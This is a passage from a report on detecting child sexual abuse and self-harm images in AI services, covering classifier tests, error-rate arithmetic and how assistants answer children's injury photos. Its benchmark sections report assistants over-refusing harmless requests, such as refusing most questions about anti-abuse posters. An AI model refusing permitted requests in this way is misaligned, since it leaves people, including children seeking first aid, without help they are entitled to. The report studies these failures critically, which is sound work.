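The software cannot detect an error in the list. If an analyst wrongly lists a harmless picture, every exact copy will match perfectly, so a stricter threshold will not prevent the false match. Some matches are wrong even when the list is correct. Ofcom shows two visibly different, unmanipulated photos that had the same hash under NeuralHash, an Apple algorithm.

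In both situations, a reviewer who looks at the upload can see that it is harmless. But only the organisation that runs the list can remove a wrong entry, and until it does, every company that uses the list may repeat the mistake. Outsiders can rarely check for these errors because possessing the original pictures would often be illegal. The consequences can be serious for the sender. At least one false accusation, described later among the individual cases, began with a hash match.

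## Tests of classifiers that look for new abuse images

Classifiers can find new abuse images that hash matching would miss, but they make far more mistakes. Outsiders have rarely measured how many, because few can legally hold the abuse images needed for a proper test.

### Two ways to build a classifier

Some developers train a model directly on confirmed CSAM. They use many abuse images and many harmless ones, and train the model until it tends to score the abuse images high and the others low. A company cannot collect abuse images on its own, so it has to work, under restricted access, with an organisation that is allowed to hold them, such as NCMEC or the IWF.

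Other developers build a proxy, which needs no abuse images to train. It combines a nudity detector, which they can train on legal adult pornography, with an age estimator. The system flags a picture if the detector finds nudity and the estimator estimates that someone in it is under 18.

François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that a model trained on real abuse images can detect images that a proxy misses, such as those where the child's face is out of view or there is no explicit nudity.

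A proxy that combines a nudity detector with an age estimator may also flag harmless pictures, such as a toddler in the bath or a naked child whose parent is photographing chickenpox for a doctor. A model trained on confirmed CSAM can in principle learn to distinguish abuse from nudity, provided that its training set also contains plenty of innocent nudity.

A safety engineer comparing products usually cannot find out which design a vendor uses, according to François and colleagues. They count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and most of the third-party tools that platforms have disclosed using come from Thorn or Google. A weakness in either company's product could therefore affect many services.

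The products also differ in how they treat the picture and what they return. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a classifier that Hive offers with Thorn, the software converts the upload into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, then deletes the original and scores only the numbers. Hive therefore stores no CSAM, but checking a flag requires the copy held by the service that submitted the picture. Google's tool gives each file a priority for human review, which Google's *Better prioritization* describes as the step before any action.

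### How well software recognises explicit pictures

NASK, a Polish research institute whose hotline, Dyżurnet, receives reports of illegal content, ran an early test on real hotline material. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) trained models to classify pictures as sexually explicit or not. The law barred them from viewing the illegal pictures, so they ran their programs remotely on an isolated server and received only the overall results.

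The test collection contained 7,688 pictures. Hotline staff had labelled 2,203 as sexual activity, 2,715 as sexual posing and 2,770 as neutral. Of the neutral pictures, 1,206 showed nudity or mild erotica, which made the test much harder than one using ordinary uploads.

The best model classified 90.17% of the pictures correctly. Since 64% of the pictures were explicit, a program that called every picture explicit would have scored 64%. The 90.17% figure combines missed explicit pictures with wrongly flagged neutral ones, so it doesn't show the recall or the false-positive rate. It also doesn't measure CSAM detection as a whole, because Gutfeter and colleagues did not test the age estimator they planned to add to decide whether an explicit picture showed a minor.

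An early version of the model, tested on a public collection of everyday photos, tended to wrongly flag people with food or other objects near their mouths, scenes with a bed, and some close-ups of hands and fingers. A bedroom selfie or a photo of a cut finger has some of the same features. Adding everyday photos to the training data helped. Adding only adult pornography made the model slightly less accurate on the hotline's pictures, which suggests that it is an imperfect substitute for abuse images. This is a problem for proxies because their nudity detectors often have nothing else to learn from.

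About 45% of the people the hotline staff had marked in the collection's pictures were girls, and only 3% were boys. The overall result therefore gives little indication of how the model would classify a nude picture of a teenage boy.

### How well software recognises children

The other half of a proxy has to estimate age from a face or body. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. They wanted to know whether developers of image generators could remove every picture of a child from their training data, so that the generators could not learn to produce CSAM.

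The researchers used two collections of web pictures labelled by hand. In one, Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates age from faces, found about 204 of the 237 pictures with a child (86.1%) and wrongly flagged about 124 of the 1,748 without one (7.1%).

On the other collection, the best method that used only the picture was LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Asked whether a picture contained a child, it found 87.9% of those that did and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. Letting the model also read the caption, and searching the caption for words associated with children, raised the share found to 93.9% but the share wrongly flagged to 35.0%, partly because a single matching word was enough to flag a picture.

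An assistant usually has text as well as the image. If a teenager writes "my little brother has this rash", the assistant can tell from the message that the picture shows a child, even if no face is visible. A simple word search would be too crude for this, as the 35% figure shows, but the assistant's own model could make better use of the sentence.

These percentages cover everyone under 18. A toddler is easy to tell from an adult, but neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by appearance. Creţu and colleagues also counted drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body, which makes their test harder than one with clear photographs of faces.

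A proxy that combines a nudity detector with an age estimator misses any picture that either part misses. If the detector finds 90% of explicit pictures, the estimator recognises 86% of the children in them, and their errors are unrelated, the proxy will find about 77% (0.90 × 0.86) of explicit pictures of children. The actual figure could be lower, because the age estimator was tested mostly on ordinary pictures with visible faces, and abuse images may not show a face.

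### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier trained on images of real abuse and published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026). A model card describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and developers in most other areas of AI now use it routinely. According to ROOST, OpenAI's was the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

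NCMEC helped design the classifier, and helped train and test it on images from past cases. The classifier could therefore learn only from abuse that somebody had discovered. If some kinds of abuse are rarely discovered, they will be scarce in both the training and test images, and the classifier could do well on the test even if it misses them.

The card also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated images. If copies of one image were in both the training set and the test set, the classifier could do well on that image without being better at finding new abuse images.

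The tool's main output is a score for how likely a picture is to be CSAM. A separate signal estimates whether the possible CSAM is AI-generated, and OpenAI describes the tool as the first widely available classifier to include one. According to AiSeek's news summary *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), the signal can help reviewers decide which pictures to look at first. A photograph may show a child who is in danger now, so reviewers might reasonably give it priority. But the signal could cause harm if it labelled a real photograph as AI-generated and a reviewer left it until later. An AI-generated nude can also show a real classmate who needs help.

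OpenAI tested the classifier offline on labelled images held out of the training set, which makes it possible to measure recall. It also tested the classifier online on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, which gives a more realistic idea of how many flags are correct. ROOST notes that neither test covered video.

Three companies also tried the tool before its release, Newsroom America reported. Their results look comparable but measure different things:

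| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, for the highest scores only |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company took a particular action |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, for one type of material |

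Some of the 75% of flags at invideo AI that did not lead to a ban may still have been correct, since a company can confirm a violation without banning anyone. SafetyKit's 90% is hard to interpret without a matching false-positive rate, because a classifier that flagged every cartoon would score 100%. The result from fal is the most useful of the three, but the same classifier would probably have lower precision in a homework app, because people who want to make abusive pictures are likely to be less common there than on an image generator.

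Access is free, but an organisation must first show that it can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. A small developer could use Coop, ROOST's free software for both tasks, but would still need people to review the pictures.

OpenAI tells developers in its moderation documentation not to send suspected CSAM to the general moderation model. The CSAM classifier cannot run inside the request that produces the assistant's reply, so an app must send a child's photo to the classifier in a separate request and wait for the score if the photo is to be checked before the assistant answers.

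### What a 48% cut in flags means

OpenAI's estimate of 48% fewer flags for about the same number of finds implies that the new classifier's precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, is about 1.9 times the old tool's (1 ÷ 0.52), whatever the old tool's precision was. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

Recall did not improve, so on average the new system is no more likely to help a child whose abuse the old one would have missed.

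The same calculation gives an upper limit on the old tool's accuracy. The new classifier cannot find more abusive images than it flags, so T is at most 0.52F, and at least about 48% of the old tool's flags must have been wrong. The old tool may have been Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using on uploads in September 2025. If so, the result does not necessarily reflect badly on Thorn, because the service sets the threshold, and a service that wants to miss as few abusive images as possible will accept many wrong flags.

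Two tools can find the same number of pictures without finding all the same ones. If each found 100 and 80 were on both lists, a service using both tools would find 120. It would also have to review the images that either tool flagged by mistake.

OpenAI could have set a lower threshold, so that the new classifier flagged as many pictures as the old tool and probably found more abuse among them. The published comparison instead favours fewer wrong flags. That benefits innocent people, because reviewers see fewer of their private photos, but it does not help the service find more victims.

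The comparison used ChatGPT uploads, so the change might be larger or smaller on another service. OpenAI produced the estimate itself, and no outside group can repeat it without access to the same pictures.

### Whom the classifier misses

Average recall can hide large differences between groups of children. The card reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out that the main CSAM signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

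The classifier missed about 39% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 10% to 16% for the other groups, so an image tagged as Black was about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected.

Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Even if the test had included only 100 images tagged as Black, random variation would typically move the result by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and the gap is at least 23 points. But this calculation assumes the images are independent. If many came from the same few cases, a single unusual series could have lowered the result.

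The labels are another source of uncertainty. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the tag covers people with a wide range of skin tones. The gap could come from a shortage of Black children in the training images, poor lighting in the pictures, or inconsistent labels, and each would need a different remedy. Lowering the threshold for every picture would find more of the missed images but also produce more wrong flags across the whole service.

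Rodriguez and colleagues expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, because researchers have found racial disparities in other moderation tools. This is reasonable, but the gaps may differ in size. A classifier trained on the UK's police database of abuse images, for example, would have learned from images of a different set of children. OpenAI's competitors have not published comparable results, so it would be unfair to conclude that its tool is worse than theirs.

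The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST. One possible reason is that families take many innocent pictures of naked babies and toddlers, which makes abuse harder to distinguish from ordinary nudity. Very young children seldom upload pictures themselves, so the weakness is more likely to matter when an adult sends an abuse image, or when an older child sends a picture of a younger brother or sister and asks whether something is wrong.

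### Ten million uploads

In the first section's invented service, one upload in a thousand was CSAM, but the share could be far lower on a large service. A second invented service receives 10 million pictures, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The classifier finds 90 of the 100 abusive pictures. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Of roughly 10,090 flags, 90 are correct, so precision is 0.9%. For any service, the calculation is:

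precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of all uploads that are abusive, here 0.00001. The next table changes only the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

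The classifier would have to wrongly flag harmless pictures a hundred times less often for nearly half its flags to be correct. With the original error rates, 72% of a service's flags would be correct, the share fal reported, if about one upload in 350 were abusive.

Flags can be useful even when precision is low. In the invented service, a flagged picture is almost 900 times as likely to be abusive as a randomly chosen upload. A team that spends 30 seconds on each flag could review all 10,090 in about 84 hours and find 90 abusive pictures, whereas nobody could review all 10 million uploads. If the service instead automatically banned everyone who sent a flagged picture, it would wrongly ban up to 10,000 people in order to ban the senders of 90 abusive pictures.

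A second classifier could reduce the reviewers' work. If it recognised 90% of the abusive pictures among the flagged pictures and wrongly kept 1% of the harmless ones, the reviewers would see 81 abusive pictures and about 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 45%, but the system would miss 19 abusive pictures instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but both might well misclassify the same ambiguous beach photo.

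A classifier that flags none of 3,000 harmless test pictures could still, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 wrong flags in the invented service. Harmless pictures are legal to collect, so developers can run much larger tests, but it is hard to find a collection with as many awkward cases as real uploads contain.

### A beach photo and a photo of a rash

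Classifiers wrongly flag some users more often than others. A classifier would rarely mistake a worksheet for CSAM, but a photo of a teenager in swimwear is harder to classify correctly.

Suppose that 50,000 of the 10 million pictures show young people at the beach, in the bath or with a rash on bare skin, and that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. That makes 5,000 wrong flags, half of the total, from 0.5% of the uploads. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but a beach photo that a 15-year-old sends to ask about a swimsuit has a one in ten chance of being flagged, compared with about one in 2,000 for other harmless pictures. These figures are invented too, but a service could calculate its own by testing each kind of picture separately.

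The two designs could treat the beach photo differently. A proxy's result depends on whether its nudity detector accepts swimwear and on how old the girl looks. If she looks 19, the system may not flag even a nude picture of her. A model trained on CSAM may respond to her pose or the framing, and the service may be unable to tell which feature raised the score.

Whether a classifier flags a child's photo of a rash depends largely on how close the camera is. A proxy would probably not flag a close-up of spots on a thigh, because a face-based age estimator has no face to assess. A model trained on abuse images might flag it, because some of those images are also close-ups of bare skin. If the child photographs their whole body in the mirror, the proxy becomes more likely to flag the picture too.

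Human review can harm a child even when the reviewer decides correctly. If a child asks an AI assistant about an embarrassing rash, for example, a stranger sees a picture that the child meant only for the assistant. A service can limit this harm by showing reviewers a blurred version first or by letting them read the child's question before they open the image. OpenAI advises developers to have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals and to avoid exposing those reviewers to more harmful material than necessary.

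### Whether companies should publish their error rates

Until November 2026, a service that bought a CSAM classifier had little public information about how often the classifier was wrong. Seven months before OpenAI published its card, François and colleagues reported that organisations often gave up on tools they could not evaluate. A team that knows which kinds of pictures its classifier handles badly can send them to human reviewers or add another check.

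Rodriguez and colleagues name companies' fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to disclosure. If a company publishes a recall of 61.3% for one group of children, a victim's lawyer can use the figure as evidence that the company knew about the problem, evidence that would not exist if the company had never measured the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues answer that hiding a risk does not remove it, which is true but does little to change the incentive. Customers could change it by refusing to buy undocumented tools, but so few products are on sale that they may have no documented alternative.

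Another objection is that the figures could help abusers avoid detection. François and colleagues compare this with computer security, where experts broadly agree that secrecy alone is poor protection and that a system should have several layers of defence. The comparison is persuasive for broad error rates, because an abuser learns little of practical use from knowing that a classifier finds 85% of abuse images. A detailed list of the poses or edits that reliably defeat the classifier would be more dangerous, so a developer could share it only with approved organisations.

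It is also hard to know what to compare a published figure with. The first company to publish imperfect results may look worse than competitors that publish nothing and perform no better. François and colleagues call this "a tragedy of first movers", and they argue that companies should publish the tests they have, including the limitations, instead of waiting for a perfect standard. OpenAI has now tried this. The immediate response from Rodriguez and colleagues praised the disclosure and demanded that OpenAI investigate the racial gap, which is roughly what a company would hope for. However, one of its co-authors, François, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release. Courts and regulators may be less friendly.

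Independent tests would reduce the need to trust each company's own figures. François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a verified collection of images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results broken down by type of material and group of children, without seeing the images. The Polish researchers worked in a similar way in 2024, so the basic method is practical. It would also help developers comply with criminal laws that restrict testing with CSAM.

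Such a server could compare recall across products fairly, but each service would still have to measure precision on its own uploads. The organisation would also need to keep its test images separate from any it supplied for training. Since NCMEC helped train OpenAI's classifier, a test based on the same cases could give OpenAI an advantage over a company whose classifier was trained on British material.

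In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of this sort. ROOST has begun a research project on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow. For children who use AI assistants, the project would be most useful if it also tested the tools on harmless beach, bath and medical photos, because a test with only abuse images cannot measure how often a classifier wrongly flags a child's harmless photo.

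## Tests on injuries, self-harm and everyday photos

CSAM tools are of little use for a photo of a cut, a war photograph from a history book or a page of anatomy homework. A service relies on a general moderation model and the assistant's own model for these images. Researchers have tested both kinds of model, but mostly on AI-generated scenes, pictures from the web and images of text, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a photo that a 14-year-old takes of their own forearm.

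### What a general moderation model returns

OpenAI's general moderation model, omni-moderation, is free for developers. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. It also indicates whether the text or the picture triggered a category. The developer then decides whether to block the picture, send it to a reviewer or let the assistant answer.

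Only six of the 13 categories work on pictures:

| Category | Works on pictures? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| self-harm | Yes | Promoting, encouraging or showing self-harm, including cutting and eating disorders |
| self-harm/intent | Yes | Someone expressing that they are harming themselves or intend to |
| self-harm/instructions | Yes | Encouragement to self-harm, or advice on how to do it |
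| sexual | Yes | Content meant to arouse, but not sex education or wellness |
| violence | Yes | Death, violence or physical injury |
| violence/graphic | Yes | The same, in graphic detail |
| sexual/minors | No, text only | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 |
| harassment, hate and illicit (six categories) | No, text only | Abuse, threats, hatred and advice on breaking the law |

A nude selfie could therefore get a high "sexual" score, but the model cannot mark the picture as showing a minor. The harassment categories also do not apply if a child uploads a screenshot of bullying messages, because the words are inside a picture. An app could get around this by extracting the words first and submitting them as text.

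The definitions also make some correct flags unhelpful. The "violence" category includes physical injuries, so it covers a cut from a bike fall and a photograph of wounded soldiers on a history worksheet. An app that blocks every flagged picture would refuse to help with first aid and history homework even if the model made no mistakes. An anatomy diagram should be less likely to be flagged, because the "sexual" category excludes sex education.

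OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for this model on text but not on pictures, so its accuracy on pictures is known only from outside tests. On text, the model scores 0.841 for self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, where 1 is perfect.

### How many self-harm pictures the tools find

The most informative test is by Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They used a language model to rewrite news captions as descriptions of self-harm, violence, sex and other harmful content, and five image generators to turn the descriptions into pictures. Eight people labelled a sample of 1,500, which also included pictures made from the original captions. The researchers then ran three moderation tools on the sample with a threshold of 0.5:

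| Tool | Self-harm: precision / recall | Sexual: precision / recall | Violence: precision / recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 93.3% / 14.9% | 98.2% / 30.4% | 93.4% / 68.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 17.5% / 64.9% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 93.7% / 63.4% |
| ShieldGemma, from Google | 9.4% / 58.5% | 10.0% / 20.1% | 59.3% / 37.2% |

The sample contained about 94 self-harm pictures. OpenAI's percentages imply that the model flagged roughly 15 pictures, 14 of them correctly, so it missed about 80 of the 94.

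OpenAI's model ranked the pictures much better than its recall suggests. It would score a randomly chosen self-harm picture above a randomly chosen other picture about 95% of the time. Many of the self-harm pictures it missed must therefore have scored below 0.5 but above most of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would find more of them.

The threshold should depend on what the flag triggers. A false positive does real damage if it blocks the picture or alerts a parent. If the flag only prompts the assistant to ask whether the child is all right, the worst a false positive does is make the child answer an unnecessary question, so a service could set the threshold much lower.

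As with CSAM classifiers, precision would be much lower on real uploads. About 6% of the test pictures showed self-harm. If one in 10,000 uploads showed self-harm, only about 2% of the self-harm flags would be correct, although this estimate is based on a single wrong flag in the test.

No picture in the test resembles one a child would send. The self-harm prompts described public figures with blades and blood, and 71.9% of the resulting pictures also contained violence. A real photo of a few shallow cuts has much less for a model to detect. But Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the tools did worse because the pictures were AI-generated, so recall on real photos might be higher. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit described later, alleges that a real photo received a self-harm score of zero, but a single case cannot show whether recall on real photos is generally higher or lower.

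The results for ordinary scenes are more reassuring. Among pictures made from the unaltered news captions, OpenAI's model flagged none for self-harm and at most 0.8% from any one generator for violence.

A newer kind of tool, the guardrail model, checks each picture against a written policy, so a service can change its rules without retraining the model. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported 92.0% accuracy for its guardrail on one collection of pictures and 91.3% on another. These figures barely measure how well the guardrail detects self-harm, because only 15 of the 2,454 pictures in the first collection and 9 of the 2,863 in the second showed it. A model could miss all 15 and still score above 99% on the first collection.

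SafeVision found 12 of those 15 pictures, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found 11. With so few pictures, SafeVision's true recall could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%. The first collection came from the web, and the second combined 650 real pictures with 2,213 AI-generated ones. Either collection may include a photo someone posted of their own injury, but the researchers did not set out to include the kind of pictures children send.

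The policy for the second collection is also poorly suited to an assistant. It groups self-harm scars, "ugly scars" and decaying wounds with beheadings and animal corpses in a category called "Grotesque". A social network might use that label to hide a picture from other users, but a private conversation has no other users to protect, and the label doesn't indicate that the sender may be hurt.

Tests of how assistants reply use equally small samples. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports human ratings of answers from five models. For suicide and self-harm, the study used 10 pictures with two prompts each, for a total of 100 answers across all the models.

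### Sexual pictures and harmless ones that resemble them

KidsNanny is a commercial moderation system designed for child safety. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a research collection of real and AI-generated images. Of these, 683 were unsafe and 371 safe.

The first stage of the system, which examines only the visual content, classified 80.27% of the pictures correctly. It found 608 of the unsafe ones but also flagged 133 of the safe ones, or 36%. A second stage extracts any words in the picture and passes them to a language model, together with a list of the objects the first stage detected. Adding this stage reduced the false positives only slightly, to 123.

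The company also ran a much easier test on 11,685 pictures without people, and every model it tried correctly passed about 99% of them. A worksheet resembles these pictures, but a photo of a teenager in a swimsuit is closer to the 371 safe pictures from the sexual category. Those 371 pictures are presumably more suggestive than most, so the 36% rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary uploads.

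The second stage helped most when the danger was in the words. Among 44 such pictures, the full system found all 25 unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. Such detection could help a child who uploads a screenshot of a sexual threat, if the flag leads to an offer of help rather than a block. The company did not test the system on self-harm, and none of its test pictures came from children's conversations with assistants.

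For anatomy homework, the wording of the policy can matter more than the model's accuracy. One policy that Xu and colleagues used with SafeVision exempts nudity in an educational or artistic context. Another has a category for adult genitals, with exceptions for art and sumo wrestlers but not for education. A labelled textbook diagram could pass under the first policy and violate the second, so a homework app needs a policy that explicitly permits educational diagrams.

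### Judging a picture together with the conversation

A tool that scores one picture at a time can miss a pattern across several. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a collection in which every picture is harmless by itself but some combinations are not, with self-harm among the categories. For example, a child might send a photo of bathroom scales on Monday, an almost empty plate on Tuesday and a mirror selfie on Wednesday, which together could suggest an eating disorder.

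OpenAI's moderation model is not designed to make that connection. *LLaVAShield* (2025), a study of conversations with several pictures, notes that the tool accepted only one image per request, so the researchers used it only to check the assistant's replies. A developer can submit the child's message along with the photo but needs something else to connect Wednesday's selfie with Monday's scales.

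The assistant's own model is better placed to do so, since it also processes the earlier messages. However, several studies suggest that vision-language models, which work with both pictures and text, react more to words than to pictures. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a test of ten models. When researchers paired a harmless question with a harmful picture, nine refused less than 26% of the time. When the question was harmful, five refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture showed.

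A low refusal rate helps a child who asks how to clean a cut. But a model that makes little use of the picture might miss a row of parallel scars beside the cut. The study counted refusals, so it does not show whether the models' answers expressed concern.

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Stronger models answered more cautiously in conversations where a picture conveyed the risk than in those where only words did. The two findings are compatible, since a model can answer more cautiously without refusing.

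*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026), the newest of the broader tests, also measures whether models respond with the right degree of caution. Depending on the picture and the request, the correct response could be to answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse. Li and Liu gave eleven models 1,181 scenarios on eight subjects, one of which was health and self-harm. The models chose the right level of caution in only 27.6% to 52.8% of cases.

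The models had the most difficulty combining evidence from the words and the image. When asked to explain the risk, they averaged about 71 out of 100 for identifying the relevant words and about the same for the relevant visual details, but only 44 for explaining how the two were related. In the case of the cut, a model could identify the wound and the meaning of "I did it again" but miss what the two mean together.

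EviSafe also shows why refusal counts are a poor measure of safety. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the fewest unsafe answers, treating 20.7% of the unsafe requests as safe, compared with 61.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, a Chinese model. But Li and Liu classed 29.6% of Claude's results as excessive refusals. Newer models may do better on both measures. The scenarios came from publicly available safety collections, not children's conversations, so the results don't measure how often either error affects a child.

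### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, or declining a request that could safely be answered, was a serious problem in older assistants. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 300 harmless questions about pictures. In one, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage". Some models assumed that "it" meant the girl.

Refusal rates ranged from 2% to 76%. Claude 3 Opus had the highest rate when used in its web app, where it refused 95 of the 100 questions about pictures that opposed something harmful, such as a poster against domestic violence. Through the developer interface, the same model refused 31% of all the questions. The product around a model can therefore affect the answer a child gets as much as the model does. Companies have since replaced all the leading models in this test, so its figures are mainly of historical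 interest.

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested 18 more recent models in *DUAL-Bench*. They turned written instructions, half harmful and half harmless, into images and asked each model to describe them. On the harmless images, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time. This is the closest evidence about worksheets, and it is encouraging, although clean printed text is easier to read than a crumpled page photographed under a desk lamp.

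GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70% of the harmful images, while GPT-5 refused 3% and usually described them without any warning. The researchers wanted models to give what they call a safe completion, which describes the harmless parts of an image, such as the layout, and warns about the rest without repeating it. GPT-5-Nano did this most often, 12.9% of the time.

That standard is strict, and withholding the harmful words is not always useful. But both common responses would fail a child who uploads a message urging them to kill themselves and asks what to do. A refusal gives the child no help, and a neutral description doesn't address the danger.

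*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image affected refusals in 17 of 22 setups of open models, making ten stricter and seven looser. In the worst case, refusals of harmless requests rose by 34.1 percentage points. A developer who tests a homework app only with typed questions could easily miss this problem.

Suppose a pupil photographs a textbook page showing a war photograph and asks why the picture changed public opinion. If a history app refuses to answer, the most likely cause is probably the app's own rules. Most of the recent models usually answer harmless questions about disturbing pictures, but the moderation model can correctly flag the photograph as violence. The app should allow the flagged photograph when the question is about schoolwork, perhaps with a brief warning before any graphic description.

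### Checks on edited pictures

Many assistants can also alter an uploaded photo, which creates a risk that a text answer does not. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes several checks. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded picture, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. If any check finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

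The system also assesses the uploaded picture together with the request to detect malicious edits. For example, a class photo is harmless by itself, but not when the sender asks the assistant to undress one of the pupils.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how the checks overlap. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and 685 of the pictures broke them. The check on the finished picture caught 87.3% of the 685, and the check on the prompt caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, leaving 27 pictures that a user could have seen.

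For version 2.5, OpenAI reports the share of hostile prompts that led to a harmful picture reaching the user:

| Type of prompt | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All categories | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |

The newer models appear slightly safer, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The figures describe the whole system, so they do not show how well the check on uploaded pictures works by itself. Neither card reports how often the checks block a harmless edit, such as brightening a photo of a rash so a doctor can see it better.

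Both cards mention minors only briefly. They refer to "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", meaning extra sets of tests, but don't give the results. OpenAI's general ban on sexualising anyone under 18 also applies to edited photos, but the cards contain no specific rule for editing a minor's photo and no figures on such edits. They don't cover, for example, what should happen when a 13-year-old uploads a selfie and asks for a smaller waist. That edit is neither sexual nor violent but could reinforce an eating disorder.

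### Three answers to a photo of a fresh cut

Suppose the 14-year-old sends the photo of the cut and asks only whether it needs stitches. The assistant could refuse, give first-aid advice, or give first-aid advice and ask about the child's safety.

Refusing to discuss a photo of an injury leaves the child without help for a bleeding arm, and a child who has self-harmed may conclude that they should not have asked. The best argument for refusing is that a photo can mislead. The assistant cannot reliably judge the depth of a wound or check whether the child can feel and move their fingers, and false reassurance could delay treatment. But the assistant can explain those limits and still be useful.

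An assistant can answer a child's question about treating a cut with first aid alone. The usual advice for a small cut is to press on it with something clean until the bleeding stops, then rinse it and cover it. A cut that is deep, gaping or still bleeding after steady pressure needs medical care soon. This advice would be enough for a child who fell off a bike. If the child cut themselves on purpose, or somebody else did it, an assistant that gave only this advice would miss the cause of the injury.

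The third answer gives the same advice and then asks something like "How did it happen, and are you safe right now?" This wording is better than "Did you do this to yourself?", which could sound like an accusation to a child who had an accident. The first aid advice should come before the question so that the child doesn't have to explain the injury to get help.

This is also closest to what clinicians do. They normally ask how a wound happened, partly because a bite or a cut from dirty glass needs different treatment, and partly because the answer may reveal that the patient is in danger. Suicide-prevention services generally advise asking about self-harm calmly and directly, and say that asking does not put the idea in someone's head. If the child says they did it themselves, the assistant can ask whether they feel at risk of doing it again, encourage them to tell an adult they trust, and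 give them a helpline number.

OpenAI's advice to developers on involving emergency services covers only children in immediate danger. A child who cut themselves an hour ago and now feels calmer may not fit that description but still needs help.

None of the tests compares the three answers, and some of their scoring rules would be misleading here. Li and colleagues count general guidance as a refusal if it does not directly address the question. An assistant that said it could not judge the cut from a photo, but explained when to see a doctor, might be scored as refusing. EviSafe's "answer with caution" is closer to the third answer. But GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote EviSafe's descriptions of a safe response, and people reviewed only a small share of the scenarios, so a high score would not show that a clinician would approve.

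A better test could use photos of realistic make-up wounds, so that no child would have to supply a picture. It could pair each photo with several different messages and have clinicians and youth workers rate the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them.

Until such results exist, an assistant that is probably talking to a minor should ask about any fresh cut, whether or not a classifier has flagged it. If it waited for a flag from a tool that misses most self-harm pictures, it would never ask many of the children who most need to be asked.

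## How services decide that a user is a minor

An assistant can treat a minor's upload differently only if the service has some indication that the user is a minor. A photo of a forearm, for example, reveals little about the sender's age, so services look at the account instead or ask the user for proof of age.

### Stated age and age prediction

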